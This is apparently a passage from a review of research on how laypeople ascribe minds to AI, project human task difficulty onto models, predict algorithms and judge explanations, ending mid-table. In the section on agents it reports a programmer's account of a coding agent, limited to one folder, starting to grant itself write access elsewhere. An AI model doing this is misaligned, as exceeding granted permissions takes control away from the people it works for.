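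*Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) found some evidence for such a default. In earlier experiments, the human opponent was usually trying to win and the computer was not, so the effects of these two differences could not be separated. To separate them, the researchers told 24 students they would play four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an AI program that analysed the student's play, and a program that followed a script. The students never saw their opponents, and a single program made all the moves at random. A whole network of brain regions associated with thinking about minds was more active when students believed their opponent was trying to win, whether that opponent was a human or a computer. Part of this network was also more active for human opponents than for computers. Abu-Akel and colleagues attributed this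 to people's habit of thinking about other people's minds even when there is no point.

This counts against Thellman's explanation, since the game was the same, but doesn't settle the matter. Chaminade's players had also heard that the robot was trying to win. His group used a stricter statistical threshold, so it could have missed a weak response to the robot.

In 2024, *Beyond human-likeness* concluded that whether people ascribe mental states to a robot depends more on how social it seems than on how human it looks. The study used a version of the game with two robots. One had a humanoid body, but its eyes were just two lights that could flash. The other had expressive eyes, but a forklift in place of arms.

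Ascribing intentions did not help the players in these experiments. Abu-Akel's students won about equally often against all four opponents, because nobody can outguess random moves. They were trying to work out a strategy that existed only in the researchers' instructions. Looking for a strategy would make more sense against some newer systems. When Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, GPT-5 did use a strategy. It adjusted how deeply it reasoned about its opponent's reasoning, and it did better than the human players.

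### Whether people think language models have minds

Researchers have often surveyed people about whether language models are conscious, though taking the intentional stance doesn't require believing that they are. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT was capable of subjective experience. About two-thirds thought it possible to at least some degree. Those who used ChatGPT more often tended to ascribe more of a mind to it, so familiarity evidently doesn't stop people from doing this. However, the survey doesn't show whether using ChatGPT leads people to see a mind in it or the other way round.

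Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming (2025) then looked at trust, in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Their 410 participants rated a language model's mental capacities and then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent, for instance better at reasoning or planning, followed its advice more. People who ascribed more feelings and other experiences to it, if anything, followed its advice less.

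These are correlations, and following advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good. Still, they suggest that people can see a good deal of inner life in a chatbot without trusting it more as a result. People's beliefs about a system's abilities seem to have more influence on whether they rely on it.

### Assuming that machines find the same things hard

Tom Ziemke (2020) gives the example of a road accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. When the official report came out, some people were surprised that the car "didn't know pedestrians could jaywalk". They had assumed that a car able to drive itself would know this, as every human driver does.

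People can ascribe a goal to a machine, such as getting to its destination safely, without assuming anything about what is difficult for it. In practice, they tend to assume that what is hard, easy or similar for people is also hard, easy or similar for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*.

The ability model describes how people judge each other. Someone judging a student or a colleague assumes that the person has a single level of ability θ in the subject, and that each task has a difficulty δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that a success reveals more about ability if the task was hard, and a failure reveals more if the task was easy.

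Suppose a good student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 15%. The good student is four times as likely as the weak one to get a hard question right, but only slightly more likely to get an easy one right. The weak student is four times as likely to get an easy question wrong (20% against 5%), but only about twice as likely to get a hard one wrong (85% against 40%). Exam designers use models of this kind to estimate students' proficiency.

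Dreyfuss and Raux locate the error in a different step, where people put human difficulty in place of the machine's. They write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where δ^H is how hard the task is for people, δ^A is how hard it really is for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, a person judges the AI's tasks entirely by how hard people find them.

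To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict their difficulty for the AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same questions to the ChatGPT of August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard, and human difficulty explained almost none of the variation in its results. GPT-3.5 suited the test because its mistakes did not follow the human pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux did not offer these figures as a description of the best models of their time, and current models are far better at mathematics.

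In the first experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, after trying the questions themselves. Another 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real score. But people expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only 65% of the hardest, although its true success rate hardly varied with difficulty.

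The participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one question and revised their estimate for another. (Other researchers call the rule people follow in making such revisions the human generalisation function.) As the ability model predicts, a success raised expectations more when people found the question hard. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a very hard question raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one.

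People who know little about an AI can reasonably start by assuming that tasks hard for humans will be hard for it. GPT-3, like people, got worse at addition as the numbers got longer, though its performance fell much more abruptly. Dreyfuss and Raux regard this projection as a natural response to limited information rather than a simple bias. It causes trouble when people persist in it despite contrary evidence, and Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment tested whether people do this.

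### Deciding which tasks to hand over

If an AI is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones, a manager who can assign tasks to either should use the AI only for the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects completely will never settle on this arrangement. After seeing the AI beat people at the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it has more ability than they do and must therefore be better at the easy tasks too, so the manager gives it those as well.

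Poor results on the easy tasks may not correct the mistake, because the manager explains all the results by a single level of ability. If the AI does well enough on the hard tasks, the level that best fits all the results can still be above the human level. The opposite mistake can last even longer, because a manager who thinks the AI is useless never tries it and so never sees evidence to the contrary. The proof uses Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics in which people make the best choices given their beliefs, and their beliefs fit the results of those choices as well as their mistaken model allows.

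In the experiment, people solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and after each choice they learned whether it had succeeded. At the end they decided who should answer ten more easy questions and ten more hard ones. One group had worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other group, the researchers called the same AI a "black box" and removed every human reference.

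Of the 59 participants with Morgan, 34% over-adopted the AI by giving it both types of question, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. The best choice was to give the hard questions to the AI and the easy ones to people, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. At the end of training, participants in the black-box group no longer treated the AI's performance on one type of question as a guide to its performance on the other.

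These groups were small. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but there the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which questions people found hard, so for the second sample they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school". The black-box group began with lower expectations of the AI, but adjusting for this statistically made little difference to the result.

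The human touches may not have been the only cause. The words "black box" may have warned people that the system was unpredictable, and a friendly robot with the same warning might have worked just as well. The mistake also had a fairly small effect. Over 20 questions, the best choice would yield about 14.4 correct answers on average, and giving everything to the AI about 13.2. Giving everything to people would yield only 10.1, so in this setting refusing the AI altogether was much worse than trusting it too widely.

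### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

People also assume that machines judge similarity as humans do. Dewey, a chatbot on the American parenting website ParentData.org, finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays its answer, which the website's staff have already checked. Its typical mistake is therefore to give a sound answer to a question the user didn't ask. Dewey's measure of closeness is related to human judgement but not the same.

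Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but a person might make the first mistake and hardly anyone would make the second. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of answers like these, given to users who had asked the same question in different words. They had parents rate the answers and kept five pairs whose answers were about equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed.

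Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents three conversations in which Dewey had been helpful and two in which it had failed. Half of the parents saw reasonable failures and half saw unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the unreasonable failures, and the drop in expected accuracy was 80% larger. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of the parents who had seen reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is only about fifteen people against six, so the choice of links is stronger evidence.

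Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange answers. The baby-food answer would suggest serious confusion in a person, but Dewey had found a close match by its own measure, and most of its answers were very useful. The argument is convincing for Dewey, but the parents didn't know how Dewey worked. It may be sensible to take an absurd answer from an unfamiliar chatbot as a bad sign.

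The same habit could also make people too forgiving of plausible errors. Someone who asks about car seats will notice that advice on baby food doesn't answer the question, but a reasonable-looking mistake is easier to miss. If users also lose less trust in the system when they do notice such a mistake, they may end up least careful about the errors most likely to mislead them. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this, because they chose failures in which the answer was plainly useless.

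### An experiment in which easy mistakes hardly mattered

If people expect the same tasks to be easy or hard for machines as for humans, they should be especially reluctant to use a tool that fails at easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this reluctance but did not find it. They were interested in jagged capability, where a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard.

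In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, while the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar feature. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid what using the tool was worth to them, so someone who thought it had an even chance of success, and who didn't mind the risk, would bid 25 cents.

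People bid less the more errors they saw, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, failing an easy question instead of a hard one lowered expectations by only about 5 percentage points. For a 50-cent reward, that would lower a bid by about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of around 5 cents, so it could easily have missed this smaller effect. The comparison is rough because their participants saw ten results instead of one, but their estimate is compatible with either a small penalty or none.

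Their participants also had a much better chance to learn the tool's pattern of success, because they saw the ten diagrams in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and then a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things affect how people react to jagged capability: "alignment", which is how well the tool's pattern matches what users expected, and "clarity", which is how sure they are of what the pattern is. A calculator's pattern, for example, is clear but not humanlike. In this experiment, the pattern of errors on easy diagrams was surprising but probably just as clear as the pattern of errors on hard ones.

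A person who grasped the pattern could bid low for simple diagrams and high for complex ones. Someone who had seen the opposite pattern would do the reverse, and their average bids might be the same. Because the main comparison used average bids, it could not distinguish people who sensibly adjusted their bids in this way from people who didn't care where the errors occurred.

Some evidence from the same experiment does point towards projection. Participants answered general questions about how useful they found AI before and after the task, and errors on easy diagrams made these opinions less favourable than errors on hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible,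 though, because people who follow news about AI may already have heard that it can fail at simple things, and no longer take such a failure as a sign of general incompetence.

Together, the experiments make it likely that people start by assuming that tasks hard for humans are also hard for machines, but that a clear enough pattern of errors can replace this assumption. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this directly by making some error patterns hard to spot. Ordinary users often have trouble spotting such patterns, because nobody sorts their requests by difficulty or summarizes the failures for them.

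### Predicting a language model from its beliefs

Human projection concerns where an AI will succeed. People who take the intentional stance also assume that an AI's actions are coherent enough to predict from its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this assumption on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

They used three kinds of cases: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they put 16 different requests to a model. Some asked how likely it thought the answer was, while others asked it to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. If the model acts as though it has a belief about the patient, a single number z between 0 and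 1 should be enough to predict all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where a_j = 1 means that the model says yes to request j, and the logit of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). The numbers α_j and β_j depend on the request. Since β_j must be positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes testing more likely. Without some such restriction, a formula with enough freedom could fit almost any behaviour and call the result a belief.

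Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for z instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The wording of a request also affected weaker models. For example, a prompt might tell the model to order a test if the chance of disease is above one in three, say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three wordings call for the same decisions if the goal is the best average result. Weaker models often needed more certainty to accept the bet, but the strongest ones largely treated the three wordings alike.

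The case for the intentional stance is therefore stronger than it was for GPT-3, whose errors fitted badly with the idea of a rational agent. If the trend continues, ascribing beliefs to language models should predict their decisions better as the models become more capable. But a statistical program made these predictions after fitting its formula to hundreds of cases, and nobody has shown that laypeople could do as well. The tasks were also single decisions, not the long series of actions that an AI agent carries out.

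With the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses combined. An ordinary user who wants to know what such a model would decide about a patient could therefore learn a lot by asking it how likely the disease is. The answer does not show whether the model is right, since its decisions can be consistent with a probability that is wrong.

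Users would also have to ask in the right conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A belief that a user finds in one chat may therefore poorly predict what the same model will do in another.

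## What makes a system predictable to a layperson

A system is predictable to a layperson to the extent that they can say what it will do with inputs they haven't tried. Predictability depends on who is predicting, what they already know and what they want to predict. Smolin and Wilder's program could predict a strong language model's decisions, but someone chatting with the same model may have no idea what it will decide.

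### Simplicity, accuracy and repeatability

Simple programs can be unpredictable. Popowski and colleagues point out that a command returning a random number is about as simple as software gets, but nobody can predict which number it will return next.

A system that always gives the same output for the same input isn't necessarily predictable either. A hash function, for example, is code that turns any text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single letter usually gives an unrelated one. Popowski and colleagues ranked social media posts by a hash in an early version of their experiment, and they note that the result looks random to any one person.

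Predictability is different from accuracy. A clock that runs ten minutes fast is always wrong but easy to predict, while a Go program can play superb moves that no amateur foresees. The two are easy to confuse in experiments, because people asked to predict a system's answer may just give the answer they think is right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore told participants to guess the "robot's" answer even when they thought it was wrong. If a model gets 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a person who knows all the answers and assumes the model does too will predict it correctly 95% of the time without foreseeing any of its mistakes.

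How predictable a system is also depends on what people already know. Popowski and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that tells American crows from common ravens. A birdwatcher could predict its output quite well, but most people could not.

Finally, predictability depends on how exact the prediction has to be. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), 86 people who weren't studying computer science watched a program play a version of noughts and crosses on a 36-square board, where a player needed four in a row to win. Participants predicted the program's next move four times. Only 10, 3 and 3 of them named the exact square the first three times, but 80 did the fourth time, so by this measure the program was close to unpredictable until the last prediction.

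Koujalgi and colleagues also graded each guess by how highly the program had ranked that square, with an "A" for any of its top four. By this measure most people did well on the second and third occasions, although only three had named the right square each time. They also propose measuring how much worse the guessed move was than the actual one, by the program's own estimate. Someone who picks the program's second choice evidently understands something about its play, but under right-or-wrong scoring gets the same mark as someone who guessed at random. How much partial credit makes sense depends on the purpose, since a near miss may be good enough for an opponent in a board game but not for someone standing next to a moving robot arm.

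### When people choose the questions

With a language model, users decide what to use it for, and they do so partly by predicting where it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, worked out what this means for comparing models. A conventional test has a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when model f answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's score is

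$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x))$$

In everyday use nobody fixes the questions in advance. People hand over the ones they expect the model to get right, so h(x|f), the share of question x among those they give to this particular model, takes the place of p(x):

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

A model affects its success rate in use through both its answers and its influence on which questions people give it. It can therefore do better than another model on every fixed test and still succeed less often in use, if its abilities lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer.

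Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can only do arithmetic. The better one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Hardly anyone has this combination of skills, since students learn single-variable calculus first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions: 50 on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. The user correctly sees that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic. After watching the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, the user concludes that it can do all three kinds.

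| Model and user | Questions handed over | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only model | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Better model, user expects it to do everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Better model, user knows about the gap | 70 | 70 | 0 | 100% |

The better model has the lower success rate in the second row, but it gives 20 more right answers than the arithmetic-only model. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a question the user doesn't ask scores zero. The weaker model then scores 50 and the better one 70 − 30c, so the better model scores higher only if c is less than two-thirds. A wrong answer may do almost no harm to a student who can check it against an answer key, but it could do a great deal to an engineer who builds on it. A user who knew about the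 gap would get 70 points from the better model whatever the value of c, so the loss of 30c comes entirely from the user's mistaken prediction.

Vafa and colleagues also consider any two models that each get some questions right and some wrong, where the stronger model gets right everything that the weaker one does. They prove that some way of choosing which questions to ask each model will always give the weaker one the higher success rate. Since the proof allows any way of choosing, however perverse, it shows that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

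*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI. If the worker overestimates the AI's success rate, they delegate too much, and AI lowers the quality of the work in a wider range of cases. A worker who underestimates it avoids some of this harm but also misses some of the benefit.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

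How often such reversals happen depends on how people form their expectations. Vafa and colleagues define the human generalisation function, b(x|x′, f), as a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its response to another question x′. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

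For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change what people expected of the other. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's expectations, and collected more of those. Given one pair that had changed expectations and one that hadn't, BERT identified the first 81% of the time. A baseline given only whether the earlier answer was correct was right 60% of the time, so people's generalisations evidently follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about. BERT's estimates also suggest that wrong answers change expectations more often than right ones. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours has little effect on people's expectations in chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to affect them. This fits the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found.

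Real models did not always meet these expectations. Llama-2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a sum of small whole numbers wrong. It also solved a puzzle that required tracking which football players had swapped positions, but failed another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

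Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's expectations, as BERT estimated them. They scored each prediction by

$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's estimated belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Confidence in a right answer earns credit, and so does doubt about a wrong one. Someone for whom a wrong answer costs α times what a right one gains should use the model only if its chance of success is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

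At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). They swapped places at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, larger models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because they give people false confidence.

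The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and the gap at 99% was only 0.013, in a sample of 500 question pairs. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Judging by the figures, people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and somebody who insisted on 99% would usually have used neither. The survey also didn't name the models and showed only one earlier answer, so it didn't measure what people expect of an assistant they have used for months.

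The result also dates from 2024, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Newer models get far more of these questions right, which leaves fewer mistakes for users to mispredict. But the questions they still get wrong aren't necessarily closer to the ones people find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method can predict from a model's internal activity, before it writes anything, whether it will solve a mathematics or coding problem. The difficulty this method detects differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. So the system contains some information about a coming failure that an ordinary user can't see.

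People may also carry expectations from one task to a quite different one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans used one simulated assistant for three kinds of task, ten times each and in random order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

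Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of beliefs between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another, and the participants couldn't have known that here it wasn't. It is harder to defend how slowly they then changed their beliefs. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall by 7 points. The participants adjusted only about half as much as such a calculation requires, even though they saw the correct answer every time. They decided whether to hand over a question mainly based on their beliefs about the assistant, so a user who started with too much confidence in it could keep delegating for some time.

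### Teaching people where a model fails

Telling people where a model goes wrong might correct their expectations faster than experience does. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of a series of exam questions. Participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its mistakes. An earlier study of the same teaching method found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people got right with the AI's help, and a person who knows that the AI will fail may still not know the answer.

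The lessons sometimes made predictions worse. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Participants had apparently applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Most participants were doctoral students in language processing or friends of such students, so they weren't typical laypeople, although those without a graduate background in computer science improved more.

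A failure pattern is worth teaching only if it accounts for a good share of the model's errors and the model fails often enough where the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues set the threshold for "often enough" at one wrong answer in three. On a collection of school mathematics problems, five such patterns covered 38% of GPT-3.5's errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had only one, covering 11%. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be too scattered to describe in a short list of warnings.

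### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues propose a general theory that people predict an algorithm accurately if and only if the concept behind it is available, compact and aligned. A concept is available if it comes readily to mind in the situation, compact if it forms a single idea rather than several, and aligned if the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way.

The theory follows the three steps people take to build a mental model of a system. They notice what the system responds to, combine these observations into one picture, and use that picture to predict new cases. Most people would fail at the first step in the crows and ravens example. Even a dog expert would fail at the second step with a program that flags ten unrelated breeds of dog, because the breeds have nothing in common. Everyone would fail at the third step with a program that is supposed to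 tell cats from dogs but often mixes them up.

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues showed each of 1,250 Americans a feed of political posts from Twitter, ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying what the algorithm was. Participants studied the feed for at least a minute and did ten practice questions with feedback. They then answered 30 test questions about which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54% of the time for the other 20, when guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was at least 80% for each of the five and at most 62% for each of the others.

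An algorithm's complexity was a poor guide to how well people could predict it. One of the five algorithms ranked posts by toxicity scores from a deep neural network built for content moderation, and another used GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality. People predicted both well, because they could judge toxicity and good writing for themselves. A few lines of code are enough to count the first-person pronouns in a post or work out what share of its punctuation is commas, but people did little better than chance at predicting algorithms that used these measures. It didn't occur to them to look for such things. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement measures, 44% thought it used them.

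Familiar criteria didn't make an algorithm predictable if it combined them in an odd way. For example, one algorithm ranked posts by good writing or by bad writing, depending on whether they had more likes than the median. People couldn't predict its rankings even though it followed this rule exactly.

Finding the right concept was the hard part. Among participants whose algorithm met the criteria, 61% described what it did completely or nearly completely, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Those who described their algorithm completely got 97.5% of their predictions right.

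### Whether the theory holds in both directions

The "if" half of the theory is nearly true by definition, because anyone who has the algorithm's concept in mind and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The experiment shows that laypeople can find such a concept within minutes, from examples alone, even when a large neural network does the ranking.

The "only if" half is a stronger claim, and some participants contradict it. One ranked the shorter post higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm combined likes, retweets and views. Two others got nearly perfect scores on the pronoun algorithm by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. In these posts, length and age happened to correlate with what the algorithms measured. Such coincidences also helped people whose algorithm met the criteria, since ranking by writing quality gave the same order as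 ranking by lack of toxicity in 85% of comparisons. A person can thus predict a system with the wrong concept as long as that concept gives the same results as the right one. But this was the exception, and participants with a completely wrong idea of their algorithm were right 55% of the time on average.

A more serious problem is that Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which algorithms met the criteria. They give reasons for each decision, and they registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to relabel an algorithm after seeing the results. Some of the decisions are still debatable. For example, they count "achievement" as an available concept because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing their successes, but people may not think of this when reading political posts.

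An earlier version of the study partly contradicted the theory. Participants predicted an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views clearly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. Many relied on other features that happened to match the ranking, and accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without these coincidences. The researchers then left this algorithm and two others out of the final study. They report this openly and their explanation is plausible, but the final experiment tested the theory mostly on clear-cut cases and provides less evidence about algorithms near the borderline. The test would be stronger if people who didn't know the results classified the algorithms as compact or not, perhaps using one of the measures that Popowski and colleagues suggest, such as having users list what they think a feed might be using.

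Availability also differs from the other criteria because a single sentence can sometimes provide it. The pronoun algorithm baffled participants because nobody had told them about it. If the words "posts with the most first-person pronouns come first" had appeared above the feed, most of them could probably have predicted it by counting pronouns. A sentence would help much less with another algorithm, which added up the average word length, the number of punctuation marks and ten times a ratio of pronouns. A user could understand that rule and still be unable to apply it at a glance.

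The task was easier than real life in some ways. Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, and two similar posts would have been much harder to order. All the posts were about politics, which probably made differences in tone stand out. The algorithms also stayed the same throughout, whereas commercial feeds often adapt to the user. On the other hand, people who use a feed for months have far more time to learn how it ranks posts.

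### Conversation and agent work

Each question in the ranking experiment had only two possible answers, whereas a chatbot can reply in countless ways. Even the general character of its replies can be hard to predict. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. Their predictions differed from the measured values for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

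Everyone has some concept of empathy, so this looks like a failure of alignment, but the way Karny and colleagues measured the traits could also explain it. They calculated the traits from the internal activity of a small language model as it processed the instructions, not from the chatbot's replies, and this method worked much better for some traits than for others. They also set the top of the scale at the strongest result they had obtained with instructions written for that purpose. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 without this reference point, so someone who gave a kind chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy could have been right about how it would behave and still have missed the measured value. Comparing the ratings with actual conversations would be more informative.

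AI agents are even harder to predict. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of how delegating tasks to agents went wrong, including cases where agents didn't check with the user when they should have and cases where they checked too often. Users therefore have to predict what an agent will do along the way as well as what it will produce. If someone could predict each step with 85% accuracy, and their errors were independent, they would correctly predict every step of a 20-step task only about 4% of the time.

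Users rarely need to predict every step an agent takes. As with a Go program, they may care mainly about the result, along with a few things the agent must never do. In one of the accounts, a programmer was using a coding agent that was only supposed to change files in a single folder. The programmer asked it to adjust a setting that was stored elsewhere, and reports that the agent started giving itself write access. "It only changes files in this folder" is about as available and compact as a concept can be, but the agent did not treat the restriction as the programmer did.

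## Which explanations help people without technical training

Hardly anyone could predict the order of posts in the feed that ranked them by first-person pronouns, though one sentence would probably have explained the rule. Explanations offer the same kind of help with other systems by telling people which factors affect the output, so they don't have to guess. But in experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept a machine's answer without making them much better at telling whether it is right.

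### What people want to know when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who know a system best are badly placed to judge what will help everyone else. He drew instead on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

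Research confirms that people who ask "why" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. Statistics alone seldom satisfy them. A loan applicant who hears that people of her age often fail to repay will want to know why they do. People also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, and expect the speaker to take account of what they already know.

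Comparisons make the explainer's job easier because the explainer has to know only the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton. If a passenger asks why the flight to Madrid left late when the flight to Lisbon left on time, it may be enough to say that the Madrid crew was missing. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports doubts that all explanations involve a comparison, but still recommends comparisons because it is simpler to explain one case than a whole model.

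Preferring short explanations can lead people to accept wrong ones. Weld and Bansal cite research in which people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with several, even when the longer one was more probable. In another study, hearing an explanation for a claim made people think the claim more likely to be true. A system designed to satisfy its users might therefore do best by giving them a simple explanation that is probably wrong.

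### One refusal explained in three ways

Lucie, the mortgage applicant whose bank showed her a diagram of its neural network, might have fared better with a simpler model. Suppose another bank starts every applicant at 500 points. It adds 4 points for each €1,000 of yearly income and 5 for each year at the current address, and it subtracts 30 for each late payment in the past three years. Applicants need 600 points to get a loan. Lucie earns €35,000, moved a year ago and has paid late twice, so her score is

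$$500 + (4 \times 35) + (5 \times 1) - (30 \times 2) = 585$$

To explain the refusal with feature weights, the bank compares her with its average applicant, who earns €40,000, has lived at the same address for six years and has half a late payment on record. That applicant scores 675, and the bank can divide the 90-point gap between their scores among the three factors. A what-if explanation describes changes that would have got her the loan, and a reason-giving explanation gives a reason that a loan officer might mention.

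| Explanation | What the bank tells Lucie | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
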